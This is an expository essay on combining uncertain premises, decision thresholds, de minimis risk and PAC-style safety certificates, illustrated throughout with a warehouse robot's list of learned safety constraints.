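Makinson's "lossy" conjunction uses the union bound to track error through an argument. Each line has an error estimate, which for a premise is its chance of being false. Drawing a weaker conclusion from a single line leaves the estimate unchanged, and joining two lines with "and" adds their estimates. The final line's estimate is an upper limit on its chance of being false.

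A designer who wants a conclusion to have a probability of at least 0.99 can therefore join up to ten premises that each have a probability of 0.999. To join all 200, the designer would need each premise to have a probability of 0.99995. The bookkeeping can exaggerate the risk when an argument uses a premise repeatedly. If 30 steps rely on the aisle 4 limit and a later step combines their results, the bookkeeping adds 0.001 thirty times, while the union bound adds it only once. Makinson leaves open whether a better method of this kind exists.

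Adams and the computer scientist Judea Pearl offered an older defence of conjunction based on limits, in which "A and B" can be made as probable as we like by making A and B each probable enough. This is true, but Makinson objects that it allows conjunction without restriction and so leaves the lottery paradox in place. It also doesn't solve the robot's problem, because the more premises there are, the more probable each must be. The robot's designers already have their constraints and can't raise each one's probability from 0.999 to 0.99995 just because they want a more reliable conclusion.

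The union bound also shows when a set of very probable claims can be inconsistent. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, used the preface and lottery paradoxes to work out how belief relates to degrees of confidence. Any set of fewer than 1/(1 − t) claims, each with a probability above t, is consistent. Each claim has less than a 1 − t chance of being false, so these chances add up to less than 1, which leaves some probability that all the claims are true together. For t = 0.999 the limit is 1,000 claims. It can't be much higher, because in a 1,000-ticket lottery with one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, but they can't all lose.

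With only 200 constraints, this gives the designers a useful check. If they find that the constraints can't all be true, the chances of error must add up to at least 1, an average of at least 0.005 per constraint. This would show that 0.999 was too high for at least some of the constraints, but not which ones.

### Adding a condition can lose everything

If two claims are each more probable than 0.5, the probability that both are true is always above zero. But learning a new fact can reduce the probability of an almost certain claim to zero. Suppose aisle 7 was empty before 6 a.m. on 99.9 percent of the mornings in the log, and the one exception was also the only morning when staff were counting stock. In that log, the aisle was never empty during a stocktake, so a robot that learns that today is a stocktake should no longer rely on the 0.999.

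The possible loss depends on how surprising the new fact is. If X is the original claim and B is the new fact, then

P(X is false, given B) ≤ P(X is false) / P(B),

because the cases in which X is false and B is true are at most all the cases in which X is false. Makinson gives an equivalent bound in an appendix.

| Probability of the new fact | Lowest possible probability of a 0.999 claim, given that fact |
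| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 or less | 0 |

Learning a common fact therefore can't make a single constraint at 0.999 much less likely, but learning a rare one could. The full list is much more vulnerable because its chance of containing an error may already be 0.2. In a warehouse that works five days a week, "today is Friday" also has a probability of 0.2. If the constraints can hold on some days and fail on others, their separate probabilities don't rule out at least one failure every Friday.

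The logicians Johnson and Parikh offered some reassurance in 2008 that the loss of probability is usually small if someone picks a condition at random from all the possible ones. In Makinson's illustration, a claim with a probability above 0.95 stays at 0.94 or higher for 99 percent of the conditions. Makinson replies that a single bad choice can still be disastrous, whether someone makes it innocently or an opponent does so on purpose. His reply seems to apply to the robot too. The conditions it meets, such as stocktakes and burst sprinklers, are not a random sample of the logical possibilities, and some are dangerous because they undermine the usual rules.

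Classical logic does not allow this kind of loss, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when another premise is added, a property called monotony. Adams (1965) argued in *The Logic of Conditionals* that, under certain restrictions, people can rely on classical logic except when they draw a conclusion of the form "if B, then C" and learning B would make them withdraw one of their premises. For example, classical logic allows the planner to derive "if today is a stocktake, aisle 7 is empty before 6" from "aisle 7 is empty before 6", but anyone who learned about the stocktake would withdraw that premise.

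### Rules learned from examples

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") semantics to describe how reliable a learned rule is when a program uses it in logical reasoning. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) defines a rule as (1 − ε)-valid if it holds with probability at least 1 − ε in a fresh case from the same source as the examples. In Juba's illustration, all the birds in an aviary fly except the penguins, and all penguins eat fish. A visitor who sees at feeding time that most of the birds don't eat fish can infer that most of them fly, without having seen any fly.

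Juba shows that a conclusion that follows logically from several learned rules is false with probability at most the sum of the rules' ε values. If 90 percent of the birds don't eat fish and the two background facts about penguins have no exceptions, at least 90 percent can fly. If each background fact has exceptions in 1 percent of cases, the guarantee drops to 88 percent. Juba also proves that no better bound is possible without knowing more about where the cases come from, provided that no rule follows from the others and the ε values add up to less than 1. The proof builds a worst case like the mistyped list by assigning each rule's ε to a case in which only that rule fails, and the remaining probability to a case in which all the rules hold.

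A validity of 0.999 differs from a credence of 0.999, although in both cases the shortfalls from 1 add up across premises in the same way. The designers' credence in the aisle 4 limit is about whether that one limit is right, whereas a 0.999-valid rule may be known to fail sometimes. Juba mentions the "frame axioms" that planning programs use, which state that nothing changes unless some action changes it. For the robot, this means that a pallet stays where the robot left it, which is false whenever a person moves the pallet but is still a useful approximation. If the robot had 200 rules that were each 0.999-valid per shift, at least one could fail on as many as 20 percent of shifts.

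Juba's paper dealt with statements about a fixed, finite list of facts. Belle and Juba (2019), in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, extended the sum rule to premises about all objects of some kind, with conclusions about particular named objects. Ge and Juba (2026), in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning*, also allow general conclusions. In their example, the rule "every squirrel is grey" is 0.9-valid if at least 90 percent of the possible forests contain no squirrel of any other colour, so a single brown squirrel makes the whole forest count as a failure.

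A general rule is less likely to hold for every case in a shift than for any single case. Suppose the robot relies on "every pallet is under 1.5 metres tall" and handles 1,000 pallets per shift. If each pallet has an independent 0.001 chance of being too tall, the rule holds for 99.9 percent of pallets but for only 37 percent of shifts, so 0.999 is the wrong probability to use for this rule in a sum over shifts.

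Ge and Juba also show that a rule's failures may not appear in the data. If nobody ever records the facts that would show a violation, the records look the same whether the rule is always true or often false. Ge and Juba therefore assume that whenever a rule fails, the failure is visible in the data with probability at least η. If the robot's log shows only a tenth of the shifts with overly tall pallets, a rule that fails on 0.1 percent of shifts will appear to fail on 0.01 percent.

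When the records are complete, the union bound is unnecessary because, as Juba notes, one can count how often the conclusion holds. The designers could take a large sample of shifts and count those on which all 200 rules held, which would show where between 0.001 and 0.2 the joint failure rate lies. Ge and Juba's algorithm does something similar with incomplete records. It keeps only learned rules that no example contradicts, and its guarantee covers all the learned rules in a proof together. If it tolerated a few contradictions per rule, the general guarantee would again get worse as the number of rules grew. Ge and Juba leave open whether a tighter guarantee exists.

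### Keeping a list that probably contains an error

Makinson sees three options for the writer of the preface. The writer could stop admitting that the book contains mistakes, but that would be overconfident. The writer could also delete statements until there was no serious danger of error, but that would leave a very slim book. Makinson prefers the third option, which is to keep rechecking the whole book for as long as the effort is bearable. After that, his two criteria for tolerating a contradiction apply: it involves many beliefs and is hard to remove.

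Makinson gives no number for "many" and says that any cutoff would be partly a matter of convention. But the union bound gives the criterion an exact basis. If k claims can't all be true, their chances of being false average at least 1/k. If two claims contradict each other, at least one has a probability of 0.5 or less. If a million claims can't all be true, the average doubt might be only one in a million, which is no reason to give up any of them.

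Suppose aisle 4 is 25 metres long, and the robot's list requires it to stay below 2 m/s there and to clear the aisle within 10 seconds. These constraints can't both be right, and the designers should find the mistake before the robot moves. Now suppose the list has 7,000 independent constraints, each with a 0.999 probability of being correct. The designers are almost sure that at least one is wrong, but throwing out the list would leave the robot with no rules, and retesting everything would take a long time. Under Makinson's criteria, they can keep the list and combine its constraints sparingly. If a trip relies on 12 constraints, the probability that at least one is wrong is still at most 0.012. If it relies on all 7,000, the same sum gives 7, which sets no useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

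Makinson's two criteria need an addition for safety work, because they don't mention the harm that an undetected error could do. A mistake in a mathematics textbook rarely injures anyone, so the main consideration is the cost of removing it. But a wrong speed limit can injure someone, and the designers have to weigh that harm against the cost of retesting. This fits Makinson's general advice to compare costs and benefits.

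Two of Makinson's objections to the "quick and dirty" policy are that it combines claims without limit and ignores available probabilities. Designers who follow the policy can answer both by adding up the constraints' error probabilities before the robot moves. They can record that the chance of at least one constraint on the full list being false is at most 0.2, decide whether that is acceptable for each use, and then let the planner treat the constraints as certain while it calculates a route.

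Makinson's other objection is harder to answer. He asks why a system that treats uncertain conclusions as certain shouldn't also accept monotony, the principle that new information never cancels a conclusion, and with it the rest of classical logic. A planner that stores only "true" does accept monotony, so it continues to rely on the aisle 7 rule on the morning of a stocktake. The total of 0.2 doesn't help, because it applies before the robot is told whether there is a stocktake. The designers also have to specify which facts cancel which constraints, and they may miss some.

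## When does ignoring a small doubt leave the decision unchanged?

The designers know that their list of 200 constraints has up to a 0.2 chance of containing an error. Whether they can ignore that doubt depends on the decision. Ignoring it does no harm if the robot would take the same route either way.

Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, proposes that, roughly, a person believes a claim if assuming it to be true changes none of their preferences among the options open to them. This is a theory of belief, but the same comparison works as a test for whether a claim can be treated as certain. If the best option is the same whether the claim is assumed true or the doubt is included, treating the claim as certain is harmless for that decision.

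### The threshold

Suppose the robot can either wait, which is worth 0, or take a shortcut past the loading door. The shortcut gains b if all the constraints it relies on are true and loses L if at least one is false. If p is the probability that they are all true, the expected utility of the shortcut is

pb − (1 − p)L.

This is at least zero when pb + pL ≥ L, which gives

p ≥ L / (L + b).

The shortcut is the best option above this threshold, whether or not the planner accounts for the doubt. Below the threshold, a planner that treats the constraints as certain sends the robot through the shortcut when it should wait.

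With b = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 100/101, or about 0.9901, so the robot can tolerate a doubt of about 0.0099. The table uses the worst case allowed by the union bound, in which the constraints' separate doubts add up.

| Constraints the shortcut relies on | Probability that all are true | Expected utility of the shortcut | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.899 | Shortcut |
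| 9 | 0.991 | 0.091 | Shortcut |
| 10 | 0.990 | −0.010 | Wait |
| 200 | 0.800 | −19.2 | Wait |

Even if the constraints are independent, the robot can't rely on ten of them at once, because the probability that all ten are true is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99004, which is just below the threshold of 0.99010. If the constraints were either all true or all false, the robot could rely on all 200.

The result also depends on how bad the worst outcome of the task is. If it is a scuffed pallet, with L = 4, the threshold falls to 0.8 and all 200 constraints together barely pass. If the robot might crush someone, with L = 10,000, the threshold is about 0.9999 and even one constraint at 0.999 fails.

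Weatherson's full test is stricter than the simple comparison. It also requires a person's preferences to stay the same when they add the claim to any other relevant assumption. When the shortcut relies on ten constraints and all the doubts are included, the robot should wait. Assuming only that the aisle 4 limit is right raises the probability that all ten are true from 0.990 to 0.991, which makes the shortcut the better option. The aisle 4 limit therefore fails the test, and so does each of the other nine, although any of them would pass alone. Weatherson proves that a person with coherent probabilities who believes two claims, and is considering both of them and their conjunction, also believes the conjunction. The drawback of the test is that adding one more constraint can disqualify all the others.

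### Which options count

Weatherson believes that the statue in front of him won't wave back at him. Yet he could be offered a bet that costs him a penny if the statue stays still and gives him eternal life in paradise if it waves. The bet wastes a penny if he assumes the statue will stay still, but is well worth taking once he includes his tiny doubt. By his own test, he would therefore not count as believing something obvious. His solution is to count only options that a person really has and takes seriously, which excludes this bet because nobody is offering it to him.

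This restriction is reasonable in a theory of what people believe, but it is too lenient for safety work, because designers could pass the test by failing to think of an option. Suppose the robot can pause and check the one constraint its shortcut relies on, and that the check is always right but reduces utility by 0.05. Checking first has an expected utility of 0.999 − 0.05 = 0.949, compared with 0.899 for going straight through. If the planner assumes that the constraint is true, it will calculate that checking only loses 0.05. The constraint therefore passes the test when the only options are the shortcut and waiting, but fails when the check is included. In general, if a robot would otherwise take the shortcut, a perfect check raises its expected utility by up to (1 − p)L, here 0.1, before subtracting the loss from checking. The designers should therefore include the checks they ought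 to have considered, as well as the ones they did.

Constraints that affect no current decision cause the opposite problem, since they pass the test however doubtful they are. Weatherson's 2005 theory excluded those with a probability of 0.5 or less. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, replied that the theory still counted too many propositions as beliefs. In their example, someone who knows that an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads must, on Weatherson's theory, believe that the next penny tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads.

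Suppose the warehouse robot never enters aisle 9. A learned speed limit there passes the test even if its probability is only 0.6, because none of the robot's decisions depend on it. If the planner stores the limit as "true" and the company opens aisle 9 a year later, the robot will rely on a guess. The designers need to record which decisions the test covered and repeat the test when those decisions change.

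### Do the stakes change what someone believes?

Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, describe a traveller at a Boston station who hears from a stranger that the train stops in Foxboro. In one version, the traveller is going to Providence on holiday and hardly cares whether it does. In the other, the traveller's career depends on reaching Foxboro soon. The evidence is the same, but Fantl and McGrath think that only the relaxed traveller is justified in believing the stranger, and that the worried one should check.

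Their main argument is that the worried traveller doesn't know that the train stops in Foxboro. If the traveller did know this, and also knew that boarding was best if the train stopped there, the traveller could conclude that boarding was best. But boarding without checking would be irrational. Philosophers use the term "pragmatic encroachment" for the view that practical stakes affect knowledge or justified belief in this way.

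Others explain the example differently. Fantl and McGrath discuss Richard Foley's view that both travellers' beliefs are equally rational given the evidence, but that responsible belief requires more evidence when more is at stake. Keith Lehrer suggests that people may know something and still be wrong to say so when a lot depends on it. Weatherson holds that the stakes affect how much confidence counts as belief, but not how much confidence the evidence supports. The robot's designers don't have to settle this dispute, because none of these views implies that the stranger's word is better evidence when less is at stake. The designers need both the probability and the stakes, however they define "belief".

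Hawthorne and Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* that when a choice depends on a claim, it is appropriate to use the claim as a reason if and only if you know it. If someone offers you five dollars for a lottery ticket with an expected value of two dollars, you should sell, but not on the grounds that the ticket will lose, because you don't know that it will. You can use the known odds as your reason instead. A surgeon may likewise be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to reason that the patient won't die.

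Hawthorne and Stanley also show that testing claims one at a time can go wrong. Suppose an action might break two laws, each carrying a £10 fine. You are 0.9 confident that each law is in force and 0.8 confident that both are. If the action is worth £19 to you (a figure that makes their example work), you should do it, because the expected fines are £18. If you assume that either law alone is in force, the expected fines rise to about £18.89, and you should still do it. But if you assume that both are in force, the fines are £20 and you shouldn't. Weatherson's full test catches this because it requires checking whether adding one law changes the decision when you have already assumed the other.

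Hawthorne and Stanley's solution is to give everything a person knows a probability of 1, so that combining known claims creates no doubt. This is hard to use in a warehouse, because the designers may not be able to tell which of their well-supported constraints count as knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley accept that this can happen. They discuss someone who knows that the coffee pot is off but feels anxious about it, and they have some sympathy for the view that this person shouldn't go back to check. An engineer in the same position would have good reason to check if checking were easy.

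In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for relying on a claim. In one example, a woman checks an online timetable and plans to catch the 12.20 express. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't know about the train, since she is right only by luck, but it still seems appropriate for her to rely on it. We sometimes demand more than knowledge, as when a mother tells her daughter that she shouldn't have left a party so late without being certain of a bus. Brown concludes that the standard varies with context. A varying standard fits the threshold, which rises and falls with L and b, better than a single requirement of knowledge.

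Ross and Schroeder agree that stakes matter but deny that stakes change how much confidence belief requires. In their example, a friend has told Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter and that another, which looks just like it, is peanut butter. Sarah gives the almond butter sandwich to a guest with no allergies, but she serves tuna when the guest is her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy. On their account, believing something involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true, which a person can override when a mistake would obviously have serious consequences. Sarah can therefore still believe that the sandwich on the right is almond butter when she decides not to give it to her nephew.

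Their objection to a changing threshold is that it makes beliefs too unstable. Suppose Sarah is eating alone and slightly prefers almond butter to tuna, and tuna to peanut butter. As her preference for almond butter over tuna fades, b approaches zero and the threshold approaches 1. Eventually the threshold will exceed her confidence, and she will stop believing that the almond butter sandwich is on the right merely because her tastes have changed. That does seem wrong as an account of belief. But this instability isn't a problem when deciding what a planner may rely on, because taking even a small risk is pointless when the alternative is just as good.

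A planner could copy Sarah by using the aisle 4 limit as a default and overriding it when the stakes are high. Ross and Schroeder point out that people can't always work out first whether a shortcut is safe, because that calculation would itself require shortcuts. The robot's designers can do much of this work in advance by calculating the threshold for each type of task and listing the tasks for which the planner may use the default.

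Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, accepts several of these criticisms. On the revised account, a person believes a claim only if they are willing to take it for granted in at least some possible decision. Being told to assume the claim must also not change their answers to the questions they are currently interested in, or their reasons for those answers. Weatherson compares two baseball fans choosing between bets whose payoffs depend on who won the 2004 World Series. One takes it for granted that the Red Sox won, while the other thinks it very likely. They choose the same bet, but only the first treats the claim as true.

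### Acting as if a claim were certain

Ross and Schroeder make the same distinction with a traveller, Renzo, who has to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50 percent chance of not stopping at his station, in which case he will owe a $5 late fee. The expected costs are $3 and $4.50, so he should take the express. If Renzo also allowed for a 0.0001 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another, the expected costs would be $3.0003 and $4.5002. He would still take the express, so he would be acting as if the scanner were sure to work without having assumed that it would.

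If Renzo keeps the 0.0001 in his calculation, he can revise it when he sees the scanner rejecting other people's tickets. If he had assumed the scanner was certain to work, no number of rejected tickets could change his mind, which is the danger Cromwell's rule is meant to prevent. One piece of evidence can be enough to change the robot's decision. The robot should take the shortcut if the odds that its constraints are true are at least L to b, here 100 to 1. One constraint at 0.999 starts with odds of 999 to 1. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the constraint is false as if it is true lowers the odds to 99.9 to 1, so the robot should wait.

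In the earlier aisle 4 example, a single overrun reduced the credence in the limit to about 0.917. If the shortcut relies on that limit, its expected utility falls from 0.899 to about −7.3. A planner that stored the limit's probability as 1 still calculates the shortcut's expected utility as 1. Before the overrun, both planners chose the shortcut, so comparing their choices would not have revealed the difference.

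Hawthorne and Stanley's probability of 1 doesn't have to be permanent in this way, because it lasts only as long as the person has the relevant knowledge. The robot could do something similar if its planner kept the original 0.999 and repeated the threshold test whenever new evidence changed that number.

Even temporarily rounding a probability up to 1 can cause errors if the planner doesn't adjust its other probabilities. In an example from Staffel, claim A has a probability of 0.96, claim B has 0.87, and "A and B" has 0.86. Once the planner treats A as certain, "B" and "A and B" should be equally probable, but without adjustment they stay at 0.87 and 0.86. Conditioning on A would raise both to about 0.896. If an action requires B to have a probability of at least 0.88, the planner will reject it even though the assumption that A is certain supports it. Rounding every probability above 0.85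 up to 1 is worse, because the planner then treats "A and B" as certain despite its 0.14 chance of being false.

Staffel doesn't think people have to make the full adjustment every time. She compares such a requirement to a university that provides bicycles to help students cross campus faster but bans them from riding faster than walking speed. If belief is meant to save effort, a rule that cancels the saving can't be the right rule for belief. Designers have less reason to skip the adjustment, since they can make it before the robot moves.

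### Rounding small risks to zero

A simpler policy is to ignore every risk below a fixed probability, such as one in a million, however bad the outcome. People call such risks "de minimis", meaning too small to bother with. Under the decision threshold, by contrast, the size of doubt the robot can ignore depends on L and b. With a gain of 1, a one-in-a-million risk is worth taking if the loss is 100 but not if it is 10 million.

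Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that such a cutoff has no place in a theory of how people should make decisions. They argue that either it leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, including the certainty that someone will die, or people with limited time and information can't use it. Suppose a fault is certain to kill exactly one of two million people, each equally likely to be the victim. Someone who applies the cutoff to each person's one-in-two-million risk will ignore a death that is sure to happen.

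The same thing can happen when a risk is divided into short intervals of time. If the robot has a 0.01 chance of hitting someone during an eight-hour shift, spread evenly over its 28,800 seconds, the risk in any one second is about one in three million. Rounding each second's risk to zero makes the calculated risk for the whole shift zero, although the actual risk is still 0.01.

The obvious repair, adding up all the risks before applying the cutoff, requires most of the work that the cutoff was supposed to save, and many people don't have the information to do it. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, describe this as a choice between applying the principle locally and applying it globally, and argue that both lead to problems. They were answering Terje Aven and Seif, who had defended the principle as a useful way to handle risk in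 practice. As the title suggests, one possible defence is to ignore a small risk only if we know enough about it. That would prevent careless estimates, but the designers could still split the shift into seconds, know the risk in each one very accurately, and round all 28,800 risks to zero.

Smith offers a different repair in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*. He measures how negligible a risk is by how abnormal the outcome would be, using the idea of "normic" support that he also applies to belief. An outcome that can happen in several ways is as normal as the most normal of them, so splitting a risk can't make all its parts more negligible than the whole.

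Unfortunately, this also means that any number of negligible risks are negligible together. In Smith's example of the fifty dinner guests, the risk that at least one stays away would count as negligible, although its probability is more than 99 percent if the guests are independent. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson and suggests ways to modify his theory. The robot would still need a limit on the total probability of harm.

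### Timid and reckless rules

Ignoring small probabilities might still seem sensible when the possible gains are enormous. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas examined this problem in a 2021 working paper, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Francis explains their main example in *Summary*. You have one year to live, but you can exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise kills you at once. Two tickets give you 100 years with probability 0.999², three give you 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on.

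Each extra ticket looks like a good deal, since it multiplies the possible years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only a thousandth. Transitivity is the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. If each ticket is an improvement, transitivity implies that 50,000 tickets are better than none, but the chance of surviving 50,000 tickets is less than 10⁻²¹. Beckstead and Thomas call a rule "reckless" if it accepts almost certain disaster for a small chance of a large enough gain, and "timid" if it sometimes rejects a slightly riskier option no matter how much more it offers. Any rule that satisfies transitivity must be reckless or timid.

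Rounding small probabilities to zero doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose you maximise your expected years of life but treat any chance below one in a million as zero. You stop at 13,808 tickets, because the next one would bring your chance of survival below the cutoff. This is timid, since no number of extra years could persuade you to continue. Yet by then you have already accepted a gamble with only about a one-in-a-million chance of survival. If you instead round each new ticket's 0.001 risk of death to zero, you never stop, which is the splitting objection again.

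Timidity has an odder consequence when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose a timid rule ranks a slightly better chance of saving a smaller group above a slightly worse chance of saving a much larger one. Suppose also that some of the people in the example are in a distant galaxy, where their survival depends entirely on a stranger's rescue attempt. Francis shows that if the stranger doesn't make the attempt, the rule's ranking can change to favor trying to save the larger group, even though our choice doesn't affect anyone in that galaxy. Reckless rules have trouble with infinite values. A person who follows one will give up any finite number of good years for any chance, however small, of living forever.

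The decision threshold is reckless too, because it maximises expected utility. With L = 100 and b = 1 million, L/(L + b) is about 0.0001, so the robot should take the shortcut even if its constraints are almost certainly false. The designers could prevent this by capping b, but that would make their rule timid. No saving above the cap could justify any further risk. In a warehouse, where a shortcut saves a few minutes and a mistake can injure someone, a cap would rarely do much harm.

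## What does a safety certificate learned from data promise?

The threshold test needs a probability that the robot's constraints are true, and so far the designers have used 0.999 without saying where it came from. Suppose they want to learn from data how much clear floor the robot needs to stop from 2 m/s in aisle 4. They run 1,000 test stops, the longest of which takes 1.8 metres, and adopt the constraint "keep at least 1.8 metres clear ahead". Every test stop satisfies this constraint, but a later stop could be longer, and the test stops may have been unusually short by chance.

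A PAC ("probably approximately correct") certificate puts a separate number on each of these doubts. The failure probability ε is the chance that the certified constraint fails on a fresh case, such as the next stop. The certificate doubt δ is the chance of collecting data so unrepresentative that the real failure probability is above ε. The certificate guarantees that

P(over data sets)[ P(over fresh cases)[failure] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

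The inner probability is over future stops, with the 1.8 metres held fixed. The outer probability is over the test data, which could have come out differently and led to a different constraint.

For stopping distances, δ is the probability that more than a share ε of all stops would exceed the longest test stop. This happens only if all N test stops are shorter than the distance that a share ε of all stops exceed, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, δ is 0.37, so the designers can be only 63 percent confident that at most one stop in a thousand will exceed the longest test stop. Reducing δ to one in a million with the same ε takes 13,809 test stops.

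### Solving with sampled constraints

Most designs have several adjustable numbers, such as a speed limit, a braking force and a clearance. Calafiore and Campi proposed the scenario approach in 2006 to handle such cases. It has four steps:

1. Collect N independent samples, called scenarios, of whatever is uncertain, such as the load and the state of the floor.
2. Turn each scenario into a constraint on the design.
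3. Find the cheapest design that satisfies all N constraints.
4. Bound the chance that a new scenario violates this design.

The last step requires new scenarios to come from the same source as the old ones, though we don't need to know how likely each scenario is. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that carries out the calculation.

The bound works because only a few scenarios determine the answer. Suppose the design has n adjustable numbers and the problem is convex, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Then at most n scenarios are "support constraints", meaning that removing one would allow a cheaper design. In the stopping example, n is 1 and the support constraint is the longest stop. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, states the general result as

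δ ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to n − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The sum is the chance of getting fewer than n hits in N tries when each try has probability ε. For n = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ.

Newer versions count the support constraints after solving the problem. A formula in *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) gives ε as

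1 − (δ / (N·C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k))

when k scenarios support the solution. With 10,000 scenarios and δ = 10⁻⁶, a design that rests on five of them has ε = 0.0064, while one that rests on 50 has ε = 0.033. A design that had to fit many individual scenarios is more likely to fail on a new one.

### Barrier certificates

A stopping distance covers a single stop, but a moving robot has to stay safe at every step. Engineers can show that it will with a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state (its position, speed and so on) that is zero or positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. If the system starts inside the safe region and each step leaves h at no less than γ times its previous value, for some γ between 0 and 1, then h never becomes negative and the system stays in the safe region.

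For example, let h be the distance in metres between the robot and a rack, and let γ be 0.5. A robot 2 metres away can get no closer than 1 metre in the next step and 0.5 metres in the step after that, so it never hits the rack.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, use a version with the signs reversed that covers a fixed number of steps, T. Their function is zero or negative where the system may start and positive where it is unsafe. At each step, the function must rise by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest starting value and its lowest unsafe value, so it can't cross the gap in T steps. They train a neural network on recorded trajectories to act as this function. The resulting PAC guarantee covers an entire new trajectory, provided its starting point comes from the same distribution as those in the training data.

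To prove that a barrier condition holds everywhere, engineers normally need equations for how the system moves. With data alone, they can check it only at the states they sampled. A PAC guarantee is a probabilistic statement about the rest.

### A one-step certificate in full

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) combines the scenario approach with barrier certificates for systems with unknown equations. Its simplest method picks N states at random from the safe region, runs the system for one step from each, and records the resulting state. Random disturbances, such as a patch of dust under a wheel, affect each step.

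The function h has a fixed negative value outside the safe region. Inside, it is a polynomial with m adjustable coefficients, built so that it can't go below zero. A solver looks for the coefficients that need the least slack ξ to satisfy

h(next state) ≥ γ·h(current state) − ξ

for all N recorded steps, where ξ is zero or more. The procedure accepts the system only if ξ = 0. If

N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂)) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

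then, with confidence at least 1 − δ, acceptance implies that at least a share 1 − α₁ of the safe states have at least a 1 − α₂ chance of leading to another safe state.

Wu and colleagues calculate the sample size using a scenario bound from Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), *The scenario approach for systems and control design*. The m + 1 adjustable numbers are the coefficients and ξ, and the bound limits the chance of failure from a random state to α₁α₂. At most a share α₁ of states can therefore have a failure chance of α₂ or more, because otherwise the average over all states would exceed α₁α₂. The table shows the required sample size when m = 10.

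| α₁ and α₂ | δ | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 280,000 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 496,000 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹² | 773,000 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 49.6 million |

Raising the confidence by making δ a million times smaller, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², takes 56 percent more data, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Lowering the failure probability takes far more data, a hundred times as much to make α₁ and α₂ ten times smaller.

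The required sample size also depends on m, the number of coefficients. Wu and colleagues describe it as independent of the number of variables in the system because the formula contains only m, but in their experiments m doubles with each added variable. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, the method therefore needs 15,053 samples for two variables and 114,253 for seven. The formula also applies only when h is linear in its coefficients. A more general function, such as a neural network, needs a different bound, which for a comparable level of complexity requires about 7.9 million samples instead of 496,000.

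The barrier adds surprisingly little to this test, because the procedure accepts exactly when none of the N recorded steps left the safe region. If the solver sets every coefficient to zero, h is zero throughout the safe region, and any step that stays inside satisfies the condition with ξ = 0. If any recorded step leaves the region, no choice of coefficients can bring ξ down to zero. Designers who want only this guarantee could count exits directly and use the bound (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ with ε = α₁α₂. For α₁ = α₂ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, they would need 138,149 samples instead of 496,000.

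Wu and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator. It certified a car that had to keep its speed between 20 and 60 km/h, with α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶. It could not certify a car following 5 to 15 metres behind another, even with α₁ and α₂ at 0.5. They used another of their methods for that car, in which the barrier does matter because it gives each state its own failure bound. The guaranteed chance of staying safe for one more step averaged about 0.84.

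The guarantee covers a share of the safe region by volume, regardless of how often the robot visits each state. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.01, one state in 10,000 could fail every time without violating the guarantee. If those states form a narrow strip beside the loading door and the robot spends 30 percent of its time there, it could fail on 30 percent of its steps. Wu and colleagues reply that the volume measures only how much of the region is safe, and that a state's safety doesn't depend on how often the system visits it. This is true, but the designers need to know how often the robot will fail. The theorem holds for any distribution of states if the samples come from it, so the designers could sample from real driving instead. Consecutive moments are not independent, so they would have to take perhaps one random moment per trip.

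### The chance of failure on the next case

The threshold test has room for only one probability, so the designers have to combine ε and δ. With probability at most δ the data are misleading, and in the worst case the constraint then fails for certain. Otherwise it fails with probability at most ε. Therefore

P(the next case fails) ≤ δ + (1 − δ)ε.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers a similar problem, in which an expert is not certain of a claim about a probability. Suppose the expert is 99 percent confident that a system's failure probability is at most 0.00001. By the same worst-case reasoning, the chance that the system fails next time could be as high as 0.01001. Almost all of this comes from the 1 percent of doubt about the claim, so lowering the claimed bound would hardly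 change it.

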